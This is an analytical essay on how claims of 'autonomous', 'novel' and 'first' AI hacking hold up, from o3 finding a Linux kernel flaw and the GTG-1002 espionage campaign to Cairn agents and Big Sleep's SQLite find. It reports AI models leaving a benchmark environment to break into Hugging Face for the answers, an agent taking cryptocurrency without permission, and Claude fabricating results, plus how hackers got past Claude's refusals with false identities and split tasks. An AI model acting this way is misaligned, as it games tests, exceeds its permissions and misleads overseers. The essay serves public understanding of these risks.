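Heelan's QuickJS experiment of January 2026 used agents that ran code and tested their own exploits. Eight months earlier, he had found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with a much simpler setup. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he gave source code to OpenAI's model o3 and asked it for a report. The model had no tools and could take no actions, so it wasn't an agent.

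He had been examining ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and had already found one flaw in it by hand. To see whether o3 could find the same flaw, he selected about 3,300 lines of the relevant code, explained how ksmbd works and told the model to look for use-after-free errors. In a hundred runs, o3 found the flaw eight times and produced 28 false reports.

Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. While reading the other results, he found a report of a similar flaw he hadn't known about. He estimated a ratio of about one useful report to every fifty useless ones. Someone who didn't know the code well could easily have missed the report of the second flaw.

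Heelan chose the program, the files and the type of flaw, and then recognised the right answer. He doesn't call the discovery autonomous, and in his title he credits himself with using the model. But o3 supplied the reasoning that made the discovery impressive. The flaw arises only when separate connections to the server interfere with each other, and Heelan realised from o3's explanation that the fix he had proposed for an earlier flaw, which he had found himself, was inadequate.

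He also selected code by rules that a program could follow, because he wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automatic system. He could not yet automate the job of sorting good reports from bad ones.

### Who did which job

The table sets these three cases beside the Cyber Grand Challenge.

| Job | Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016 | Illinois website paper, 2024 | XBOW on HackerOne, 2025 | Heelan and o3, 2025 |
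|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | organisers | researchers built the test sites and picked the live ones | staff and software, from programmes open to testing | Heelan, including the type of flaw |
| Building the scaffold | teams, over two years | researchers, in as few as 85 lines of code | the company's engineers | almost none: a prompt and a script to repeat it |
| Supplying accounts or documents | organisers supplied the software to analyse | researchers supplied six documents | users may supply login details | Heelan supplied the code and an explanation of it |
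| Approving steps | nobody | nobody | nobody, by the company's account | no steps to approve |
| Choosing among runs | nobody | researchers counted one success in five as a success | engineers may adjust the system after 100 attempts | Heelan read the results of 100 runs |
| Checking results | automatic scoring, which judges then verified | researchers, against a goal set for each flaw | validators, then staff, then the companies concerned | Heelan |

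None of the four had an approval gate, but real attacks can have them. The people behind GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, kept several.

Having few human jobs in its column doesn't show that a system is more skilled. Mayhem needed the least help but finished last against human teams. Heelan did nearly every job himself, yet o3 found a flaw he had overlooked in code he knew well. "Autonomous" describes how people and a machine divided the work, so readers who take it to mean "highly capable" will misjudge both results.

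### When the AI picks the target

In each of those cases, people decided which systems the machine could attack. In July 2026, an AI attacked a company that nobody had chosen as a target. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its servers (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack while it was testing them on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark. The models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers.

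OpenAI's staff had set the hacking task, built the environment and made the models less likely to refuse, but they had not told the models to attack Hugging Face. The models inferred that the company might hold the solutions. Doing something nobody asked for is a further sense of "autonomous", and a system can be autonomous in the other senses without it. XBOW's tool also chose its own steps, but its makers wanted it to attack the sites it attacked.

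Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed further incidents over the next few weeks. ABC News' *A concern to all* (2026) called them "autonomous hacks" and wrote that they seemed to show AI mounting cyberattacks "on its own initiative". The same article cites analysts who noted that the companies had deliberately removed safeguards and that each model was pursuing an objective people had given it. Both descriptions can be correct, because the models chose the means, and in OpenAI's case the victim, but not the goal.

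The companies' vocabulary varied. OpenAI's notice calls the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and doesn't use the word "autonomous". Some weeks later, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said at the Black Hat security conference that "fully automated offensive attacks are real now" (Higgins 2026, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*). Under the distinction used in robotics, "automated" is too weak here, because nobody had written a procedure for attacking Hugging Face.

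An action that nobody asked an AI to take isn't necessarily harmful, or even a hack. *The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane* (Lake, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was working on a statistics project and, without being asked, fetched vote totals from a website run by the state of Georgia. Anthropic first said that the model had got around a paywall, then confirmed that it had used a public site. In another case, an OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency without permission from a wallet that didn't belong to it to pay the fees for a coding task. The coins came from a test network and had little real value.

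### Does the word shift the blame?

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that describing the Hugging Face attack as an AI acting on its own humanises the software and deflects criticism from OpenAI. He said that people had decided to turn the safeguards off and that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt.

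Others have made the same objection more strongly. The security consultant Joseph Steinberg told Lake that the owners of an AI that hacks should be criminally responsible, because they, not the AI, receive the profits. Higgins quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worries about people who build and deploy these systems and then blame "a system from nowhere".

Security practitioners add that such language can make a preventable failure look inevitable. In Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, lists ordinary precautions for companies, such as monitoring agents and restricting their permissions. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the heads of AI companies for presenting "rogue" behaviour as bound to happen.

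The word "autonomous" conveys that a model may look for targets on its own, which people need to know when they plan the next test. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations, and he singled out the apparently independent choice of Hugging Face. Cools's statement that the system followed its instructions leaves out this choice. The instructions called for complex attacks within a test, not for a break-in at another company.

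OpenAI is still responsible for containing its models, even if they chose the target themselves. Similarly, a farmer whose bull gets through a weak fence and tramples a neighbour's garden is responsible for the fence, although the bull chose the garden. A company that knows its models may act without being told to has more reason to contain them, so calling the models "autonomous" can strengthen the case against the company.

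The objection remains fair when accounts mention the models' choices and leave out the company's. OpenAI describes both in its notice, where it says it deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test. Higgins points out that METR, the outside evaluation group that examined what the models had done, did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

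## How much of a real attack the AI carried out

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In most attacks that involve AI, though, people choose the victims, and it is unclear how much of the work they leave to the AI. Anthropic said in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of "tactical operations" independently. Security practitioners soon disputed the figure.

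### Six phases and three kinds of approval

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Their framework divided each attack into small jobs, passed these to several copies of Claude and combined the results. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

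The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | almost nothing | picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
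| 2. Mapping the targets | catalogued hundreds of services, on several targets' networks at once | gave the initial direction |
| 3. Finding and exploiting a flaw | found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, reported on it and, once it had permission, used it | reviewed the report and approved the attack |
| 4. Moving through the network | collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
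| 5. Collecting data | searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | approved what to take |
| 6. Writing it up | documented the whole attack | apparently passed the access on to other teams |

People had to approve the start of the attack proper, the use of stolen credentials and the final removal of data. These approvals did not cover every harmful act. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use and downloaded the results to a "local system", all before the operator reviewed anything. If that system belonged to the hackers, the data had already left the victim's network before a person approved its removal. MITRE, which describes the campaign in its ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, interprets the download as gathering the data before removing it.

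It is also unclear how often Claude had to ask for human approval in phase 4. According to Anthropic's overview, people authorised the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines. According to its account of the phase itself, they gave general approval and then gave separate authorisation only for "particularly sensitive systems", so Claude may have entered the others without asking.

The operators also had to check all of Claude's results carefully, a job that the phases leave out. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic calls the need for this checking "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

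### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at the percentage. It cites the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity as evidence, but doesn't define the unit of work it was counting. Its two worked examples, a break-in and the database theft, contain enough numbers to try some possible units.

In the break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the total working time was therefore between 0.8% (2 of 242 minutes) and 14% (10 of 70 minutes). In the database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, so the operator's share was between 1.4% and 14%.

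Anthropic estimates that humans did 10% to 20% of the work. Most of the range calculated from the times it reported is below that estimate, which suggests that Claude did a larger share, measured by time, than Anthropic claimed.

Counting the steps in the examples gives a different result. Anthropic lists fourteen steps by Claude and two by the operator for the break-in, and nine by Claude and two by the operator for the theft. The operator's shares are 12.5% and 18%, both within Anthropic's range. This may be a coincidence, because the steps differ greatly in size. For example, scanning a target's whole infrastructure and approving an attack each count as one step.

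| What is counted | Human share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time, in the break-in | 0.8% to 14% | 2–10 minutes against 1–4 hours |
| Time, in the database theft | 1.4% to 14% | 5–20 minutes against 2–6 hours |
| Listed steps, in the break-in | 12.5% | 2 of 16 |
| Listed steps, in the database theft | 18% | 2 of 11 |
| Individual requests | close to zero | thousands of requests at peak, and a few human approvals |
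| Decisions at the approval gates | 100% | a person made each one |
| Successful break-ins that needed a person's approval | 100%, if all followed the described procedure | people approved the move to active exploitation |

None of these figures is the true one. "Claude did nearly all the work" and "nothing went ahead without a person's approval" can both describe the same break-in, because approving a step can take very little work even when the attack can't continue without it.

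Anthropic gives Claude's 80% to 90% as a share of "tactical work" but the people's 10% to 20% as a share of "total effort". The two shares add up to 100% only if tactical work and total effort are the same thing, but Anthropic also describes the people's role as strategic. If strategic work comes on top of tactical work, either people did more than 10% to 20% of the total or Claude did more than 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

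The total may also be missing some human work. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude, so it may not have seen the hours the hackers spent building their framework, testing doubtful passwords by hand or using the access they had passed to other teams. If Claude was inventing some results, the operator's two to ten minutes can hardly include the time needed to check every result carefully.

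The speed of the campaign is weaker evidence of autonomy than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic says the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance", because requests arrived at a sustained rate of several per second. That rate shows that nobody was typing each command, but an ordinary scanner following a fixed procedure also sends several requests per second. Some of the coordination in this campaign also followed a fixed procedure, because the hackers' own software tracked each attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

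What Claude did between the gates is better evidence of autonomy. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote an exploit tailored to a flaw it had just found, and worked out on its own which stolen credentials gave access to which systems. These actions depended on the results of the previous step, so nobody could have fully scripted them beforehand.

An AI's share of the work in an attack can differ from its share of the successes. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* describes a 2026 campaign in which a Chinese hacker used the model DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them. Investigators estimated that the system did in minutes what would have taken hundreds of hours by hand, and it found three systems running vulnerable versions. Its attempts to break in failed, but the hacker also attacked other targets manually. Investigators confirmed data theft from three systems and the ability to run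 commands on eleven others, but these totals combine automated and manual attempts. Measured in hours of equivalent human labour, the AI's share of the work would have been very high, regardless of how much it contributed to the thefts.

### The critics' objections

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else. He complained that other users had to put up with refusals, flattery and hallucinations. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the hackers had invented nothing new and had used standard tools that existing defences could detect. He also criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems.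 Ars Technica questioned the use of removing people from the work if so few of the attacks succeeded.

Tentler's complaint and the lack of indicators both concern the evidence. Without indicators, outsiders could not look for the campaign in their own records, and they had only Anthropic's account of what Claude had done. Anthropic sells AI models, so it might also benefit from a story about how capable they are, even an alarming one.

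Anthropic's report partly answers Tentler. The model sometimes refused the hackers' requests, and they got around this by using false identities and splitting up the work. It also hallucinated, so they had to check its output. But Anthropic published none of the prompts or logs that would let a sceptic judge how well the hackers' method worked.

On indicators, Anthropic says it notified the authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". This may have protected the victims, but it doesn't help an outside researcher verify the account.

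Soon after publication, Anthropic also corrected the peak speed in its shorter public summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction makes the campaign look much less superhuman, but it does not change the 80% to 90% figure.

The points about standard tools and low success could both be right even if every fact in the report is true, because they concern what readers will infer from words such as "autonomous" and "highly sophisticated". Anthropic agrees that the hackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security software, and says that their own programming went into connecting it. Using standard tools has little bearing on autonomy, since an attacker can work alone with tools that others made. It matters more to the claims that the campaign was a first.

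A low success rate doesn't disprove autonomy either, as Mayhem's last place against human teams showed. If "a handful" means four or five, the hackers got into about 13% to 17% of their targets. Claude therefore probably did most of its independent work on attacks that failed, which the "80 to 90%" figure doesn't reflect.

The approval gates are a more direct reason to doubt the word "autonomous", and Anthropic describes them openly. Its report uses the heading "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision", calls the campaign "AI-orchestrated" in the title, and usually qualifies its claims with "largely" or "approximately". Someone who saw only the percentage, and not the full report, would not know that people approved the important steps.

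Anthropic's comparison with its earlier cases is easier to defend than its percentage, because the comparison doesn't require an exact unit of work. In an operation Anthropic had described that summer, people directed the intrusions throughout, whereas GTG-1002's operators mostly reviewed and approved the AI's work.

MITRE describes the campaign without using the word "autonomous". Its entry says the operators used Claude Code to "automate cyber operations" with "minimal human involvement". Nearly every line describes something the attacker did, such as using Claude to scan a network or create an account. According to MITRE, the attacker also reviewed and approved a summary of the collected data before removing the data. This wording makes it clear that people were responsible, but "automate" makes it harder to distinguish Claude choosing steps from a scanner running a fixed routine. Because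 the entry closely follows Anthropic's account, it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

### A list of addresses and one goal

A year later, Amazon reported an attack in which people made far fewer decisions. On 10 September 2026, its threat analysts found a server that an attacker had left open to the internet without a password. The server was running Cairn, a free, open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents. Amazon could read the attacker's prompts and the agents' output, according to Greig (2026) in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*.

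The attacker gave the agents a list of addresses belonging to universities in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning a command line on a server. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, said the agents planned and adjusted their approach "without the operator choosing each next step". *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the campaign lasted about 48 hours and that Amazon has moderate confidence in a link to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets.

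Most of the campaign failed. The agents took 148 steps over about 16 hours to attack one university's database server, but never got in. Against another target, they collected about 80 real usernames and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over more than six hours, which also failed. The usernames came from sources including staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers (Zorz, 2026, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*). The agents also changed methods repeatedly when one didn't work, and overall they did much more than run a fixed list of tests.

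The third target ran MONAI Label, an open-source program that helps people label medical images with AI. The agents explored the program, found that its upload feature didn't properly check where it saved files, and used this flaw to write their own files to the server. They did this about 11 minutes after first mapping the program, which is less than 1% of the time they had spent on the two failures.

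Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, corrects Dark Reading's headline claim that the agents gained root, or full control of the machine, in 11 minutes. They gained only a first foothold in that time, which is still remarkable, and used the same flaw to gain root in a later session.

The operator then intervened for one session. Zorz reports that the operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same vulnerable software, and directed them to attack other machines there. Greig states the break-in at the second university as fact, but Zorz reports only that Amazon's analysts believe the attacker got in through the same flaw. It is therefore unclear how much of that break-in the agents did. As with GTG-1002, an investigator who sees only one system's records may miss work that people do elsewhere.

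"Zero-day" is a fair description of the MONAI Label flaw. According to Greig, Amazon has high confidence in the term because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw. Somebody could have reported it to the maintainers privately, but on the available evidence the flaw meets all five established definitions and the Illinois researchers' definition.

"Autonomous" is also a fair description if it means that the agents chose their own steps. The operator still chose the victims and the goal, and Cairn's developer built the scaffold. GTG-1002's operators had to approve the move from exploring a target to breaking into it, but the accounts of this campaign describe no such approval step for the medical program.

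The goal may help explain why the agents needed so little supervision. An agent that believes it has a command line on a server can check by running a command, so invented results are less of a problem. But when Claude told GTG-1002's operators that it had made a critical discovery, someone had to judge whether the information was secret or important.

Cairn has also been used in other campaigns. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes autonomous breaches with the same framework, and a September study by the company Gambit Security found a group using it to break into online retailers for money. Eyal Sela, who wrote the Gambit study, told Greig that Cairn is a general problem-solver with no built-in structure for hacking, which makes it less predictable than specialised tools. If so, more of the decisions about how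 to attack would be made by the model rather than by whoever wrote the framework.

### Google's report on multi-agent attacks

Google reached a similar conclusion from studying a different kind of system. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers attackers who use frameworks made up of several agents. Its main case is a system that the researchers found on an exposed server. They named it exploit_agent and linked it to Russian speakers because of comments in the code.

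*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that exploit_agent watches widely used software for patches and compares the code before and after each one. It infers the flaw from the changes, then drafts an exploit and runs it against machines without the patch. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's models the same basic task, but exploit_agent went on to attack real organisations. It targets n-days, so "discovery" here means working out what the vendor has just repaired.

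Google said that attackers had used tools like this to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", with nobody in the loop. Otto's article makes a broader claim, that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", which includes more than finding and exploiting a flaw. Investigators also found scripts on the server for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing hidden access, but their presence doesn't establish who or what ran them.

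People also did some of the work around the attack. A configuration file included instructions for the user on where to enter the access keys for the AI models. Stolen data on the server came largely from French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, takes this as a sign of the operator's particular interests. If so, a person probably influenced the choice of victims.

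Google used both "automated" and "autonomous" for these attacks, and each word suits part of exploit_agent. The system as a whole is automated because it compares, infers, drafts and attacks in a fixed sequence. Writing the exploit is autonomous because the model has to choose its own steps to attack a flaw the system has just inferred. In Cairn, the agents decide more of the sequence, so "autonomous" is a better word for the university campaign.

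### The 2025 objections a year later

Of the objections, Tentler's doubts about whether attackers could get models to do such work have held up least well. Amazon and Google each found a different group using a different system, and Amazon could follow the agents' attempts in the server's records. These findings don't confirm Anthropic's percentage, because models improved greatly in the intervening year and an attack in September 2026 is not evidence of how much Claude did in September 2025.

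The complaint about missing evidence applies less to the MONAI Label case than to GTG-1002, because outsiders can now check that the flaw is real. It has a public CVE number, and the program's maintainers have published an advisory and a fix. Constantin reports that CISA added it to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Outsiders still have to rely on Amazon for what the operator typed and what the agents did without help.

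Beaumont's point about standard tools applies only partly to this case. Cairn is a freely available tool, and the flaw it found belonged to a familiar type. But defences that recognise known exploits would not necessarily have stopped the agents, because nobody had published an exploit for this flaw. His point still holds for attackers in general. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that most attackers were still going after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

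The objection about low success rates has held up best. Cairn's agents failed on two of the three targets described in detail. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the PHP2Shell patches in October. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably written by AI. Google found stolen data on exploit_agent's server but has not disclosed how many organisations the system broke into.

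A low success rate is less reassuring, though, when failures do little to set the attacker back. A human team might have given up after spending 16 hours on one server and six more on guessing passwords. The agents kept going until they reached the medical imaging program, and one exploitable flaw was enough to get them in.

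## What makes a finding "novel" or a "first"

The flaw that Cairn's agents found in MONAI Label was novel in the sense that nobody had reported it, but the type of flaw was not new. Programmers have been forgetting to check where uploaded files end up since the early days of the web. A company can also nearly always make a true claim to a "first" by describing its result narrowly enough, but readers may then remember a broader claim that is false.

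### Six things that can be new

People who write about AI hacking use "novel" for at least six things, and a reader would have to check each of them differently.

| What is new | Example | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| an instance of a known class | the MONAI Label flaw | an earlier report of the same flaw |
| a class of flaw | Spectre, published in 2018, which leaks data through a processor's guesses about what to do next | an earlier description of the same kind of flaw |
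| an exploit for a known flaw | the exploits that exploit_agent drafted from patches | an earlier exploit that the system copied |
| a technique | return-oriented programming, published in 2007, which assembles an attack from fragments of the victim's own code | earlier use of the technique |
| something the model had not seen | the fourteen flaws in the Illinois team paper | a description of the flaw in the training data or the prompt |
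| something only AI could have done | the volume of work by a North Korean group, described below | a person or an ordinary tool doing the same |

Security companies often use "novel" to mean only that the particular flaw is new. Intruder, which sells security testing, describes using language models to find "novel vulnerabilities". Its evidence is an SQL injection flaw in a WordPress add-on with more than 300,000 users. The attack took several stages and the company calls the flaw a zero-day, so this was a real discovery. But it was not the new kind of attack a reader might expect, because attackers have used SQL injection since the 1990s.

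Whether a flaw is a new class or an instance of an old one also depends on how narrowly the classes are defined. Spectre introduced a family of attacks, but it also belongs to the older and broader family of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing. People can therefore make a finding look novel or routine by choosing a narrower or broader definition of its class.

"Novel" can also describe a technique that the AI had no part in inventing. PROMPTSPY is Android malware that queries Google's Gemini model about which parts of the screen to press. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group called the malware's defence against removal novel. That defence includes an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button that intercepts the victim's taps. Android malware had used invisible layers for years, so at most this use of them was new. Google gives no indication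 that the technique came from Gemini.

The date of a model's training data is not enough to establish that something is new to the model. The same report describes attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude that contains lessons from more than 85,000 flaws, which a Chinese bug bounty platform collected between 2010 and 2016. Even if a flaw was published yesterday, a model with this add-on could have information about a very similar one in its prompt.

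Claims that only AI could have done something are the most ambitious. Google's analysts saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. They judged that the collection of exploits "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". That is plausible, but "impossible" would be too strong, because a government with enough trained staff might manage it. Testing a stronger claim would require a comparison with people or conventional tools on the same task. Google attempted such a comparison in 2024, after Big Sleep found the flaw in unreleased SQLite code.

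### Two flaws in SQLite

Another AI system had found a flaw in SQLite a few months earlier, during DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws unaided. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes its entry, Atlantis, which combines language-model agents with conventional program analysis. The team didn't know beforehand that SQLite would be among the programs. Atlantis found the flaws it needed to reach the final, plus one that the organisers had not intended, which earned no points.

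This extra flaw arises when a user names a setting but leaves out its value. SQLite then reads one item past the end of a list. The memory there contains only zeros, so the program tries to use address zero and crashes. Team Atlanta concedes that "human researchers might consider this bug trivial". SQLite's developers fixed it on 6 August 2024.

The discovery prompted Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, and its partners at Google DeepMind to try Big Sleep on SQLite and look for something more serious. They collected recent changes to the program's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent the description and text of each remaining change and asked it to search the current code for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. They explained that this starting point suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

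The successful run started from a large change to the way SQLite plans its searches. The agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, suspected that the program might mishandle certain search conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed a component that was missing from its copy of SQLite. It looked through the source code for a substitute, wrote a new test and crashed the program, though in a slightly different place from the one it had been investigating. It then explained the cause correctly and wrote a much simpler test that triggered the same flaw.

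Google's researchers wrote that even with the explanation, working out how to trigger the flaw would not have been trivial for them. They reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reported that the agent started from a recently patched vulnerability and looked for a similar one, which overstates how useful that starting point was. Google describes the starting points only as recent changes, and says the flaw was "only loosely related" to the change the agent started from. The researchers still narrowed the search considerably by choosing the program and the changes.

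### Is it only pattern matching?

Sceptics often dismiss such results as pattern matching. They argue that a model was trained on descriptions of thousands of past flaws and finds a new one because the code resembles something in its training data. On this view, recognising a known type of mistake in different code falls well short of discovery.

*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* attributes the recent jump in models' skill partly to what they learned from many contest write-ups, research papers and conference talks. Similarly, Team Atlanta wrote its own experts' habits of reading code into the prompts for Atlantis.

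But human researchers also learn from write-ups, papers and talks, and most of what they find belongs to known classes. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection, which top MITRE's 2025 ranking, are both decades old. Google Project Zero built Big Sleep partly because attackers kept finding variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and it believes that searching for variants by hand is cost-effective for attackers. If recognising an old mistake in new code doesn't count as discovery, then neither does the work of most people credited in the CVE catalogue.

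SQLite's maintainer fixed the bug Team Atlanta had found and added the same check to two similar-looking functions. Team Atlanta praised this as an example of developers' memory for risky code, which it said automatic patching lacks. But it also pointed out that both functions already contained a check, so the new ones were unnecessary. SQLite's developers later removed the extra checks.

"Pattern matching" also leaves out much of what Big Sleep did. The agent may have become suspicious of the search conditions because they resembled old flaws. But it then recovered from a failed test, found another way to reach the code and traced the crash to its cause. Those steps depended on the results of experiments with this particular program.

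The objection is stronger against predictions than against findings. Discovering many new instances of old classes is good evidence that a system will find more of them, but much weaker evidence that it will invent a new class. This matters to defenders because they can prepare for known classes in bulk, for example by moving to programming languages that prevent memory errors, while a new class may get around all such preparations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the types of flaws that people discover. That change could be entirely among old types, so this finding alone isn't evidence of new classes.

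### Google's "first public example"

When Google Project Zero announced the SQLite flaw in November 2024, it wrote that it believed this was the "first public example" of its kind. The claim covered only memory-safety flaws that were exploitable and previously unknown, and that an AI agent had found in "widely used real-world software". Each of these qualifiers excludes possible rivals, so Project Zero was not claiming the first flaw found by AI.

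"Public" excludes any findings that companies, governments or criminals had made with AI and kept secret. Google could hardly have made a claim about those. The word also makes the claim easy to test, because a single earlier publication that met the other conditions would refute it.

The term "AI agent" excludes systems in which a language model only assists. By August 2023, another Google team had begun using language models to improve fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs to see what breaks (Google, 2024). The models wrote the small pieces of code that connect the fuzzer to the program under test. If one of these pieces helped the fuzzer find a serious memory error, an AI system would have contributed to the discovery, but the discovery would not count as an AI agent's.

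The flaw was "previously unknown", but there had been little time for anyone to find it. The faulty code had never appeared in an official release, and one of the existing fuzzing set-ups still contained an older version of the function, which did not have the flaw. An agent that finds a flaw people have overlooked for twenty years has outdone many more searchers than one that finds a flaw in last month's code.

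"Memory-safety" excludes web flaws and mistakes in a program's logic. According to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, Google clarified that it was claiming a first only for memory-safety flaws and that AI tools had already found other types.

The phrase "widely used real-world software" accurately describes SQLite, which is among the most widely used programs in the world, but nobody outside development was using the version with the flaw. Google disclosed this and presented it as an advantage, since attackers had no chance to use the flaw.

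Critics of the announcement attacked the remaining word, "exploitable". They argued that Team Atlanta's bug met every condition in Google's sentence and was in a version of SQLite that people were using. Google could exclude it only by not counting a crash as an exploit. But the usual definitions of a vulnerability, including the CVE Program's, include harm to availability, and a crash makes a program unavailable.

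Google's defence rests on how its flaw affects memory. In the test copy, a built-in check detected the error and stopped the program, so the agent had only caused a crash. Ordinary releases leave out that check, and when the researchers tested a copy without it, the program wrote outside its allotted space and damaged part of a pointer, a stored memory address that it was about to use. Corrupting a pointer can sometimes let an attacker take control of a program, while trying to use address zero normally stops it. Google's flaw was therefore probably more dangerous, and the body of the post calls it "likely exploitable". The opening paragraph omits "likely", and Google did not publish a working exploit.

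Some critics thought neither flaw deserved the word because an attacker must already be able to give SQLite commands. SQLite's developers play down bugs such as CVE-2025-6965 for the same reason. The component with Google's flaw is also switched on by default only in SQLite's command-line tool, not in the library that other programs contain. However, SQL injection lets outsiders send such commands, and they could then use a memory error to take over the server as well as steal the database.

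The table compares the two flaws with those that machines in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge found without the organisers having planted them.

| Condition | Big Sleep | Atlantis | 2016 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| public | November 2024 | earlier in 2024 | 2016 |
| AI agent | yes | yes, with conventional analysis | they acted alone, but without language models |
| previously unknown | yes, in very recent code | yes | yes |
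| exploitable | probably, in Google's judgement | to crash the program | the contest rewarded working exploits |
| memory-safety | yes | yes, since it reads past the end of a list | typically |
| widely used software | yes, but an unreleased version | yes, a released version | no, programs written for the contest |

Google's claim to be first is therefore defensible only if "exploitable" means more than "can be made to crash". Many practitioners do use the word in that narrower sense in conversation, and Google mentioned Team Atlanta's find in the next sentence, so it wasn't hiding that find. But a claim to be first is weak if it depends on a narrow reading of one word. If the sentence were shortened to "the first time AI found an unknown flaw", it would be wrong by at least eight years.

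Google's researchers tried to find the flaw again with AFL, a well-known fuzzer, and failed after 150 hours of processor time. They acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to programs that take text commands, and that the usual fuzzing of SQLite had missed the flaw largely because of how people had set up the fuzzers. They concluded that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep. The experiment showed that the agent could find a flaw that existing tests had missed, but Google did not claim that only AI could have found it.

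News coverage kept some of these qualifiers and dropped others. SecurityWeek called the find "possibly the first example" and explained that users were never at risk. ITPro wrote in its headline that Big Sleep had found a "zero-day vulnerability in the wild", though its article explained that the fix came before any official release. "Zero-day" is defensible, but "in the wild" is wrong because users didn't have the vulnerable code and so couldn't have been attacked through it.

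### GTG-1002 and the "first documented case"

Anthropic claimed several different firsts when it described GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude. In its report, it claimed a first for a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", hedging with "what we believe is". It also claimed, without that hedge, a first for "agentic AI successfully obtaining access to confirmed high-value targets" for gathering intelligence. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic claimed a first for a large-scale attack carried out "without substantial human intervention".

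Much depends on the words "largely" and "substantial", and neither has a threshold. According to the summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Whether that is substantial depends on what one counts, as does the 80% to 90% figure. The claim about high-value targets avoids this problem because it depends on two facts, whether the break-ins happened and what the victims were.

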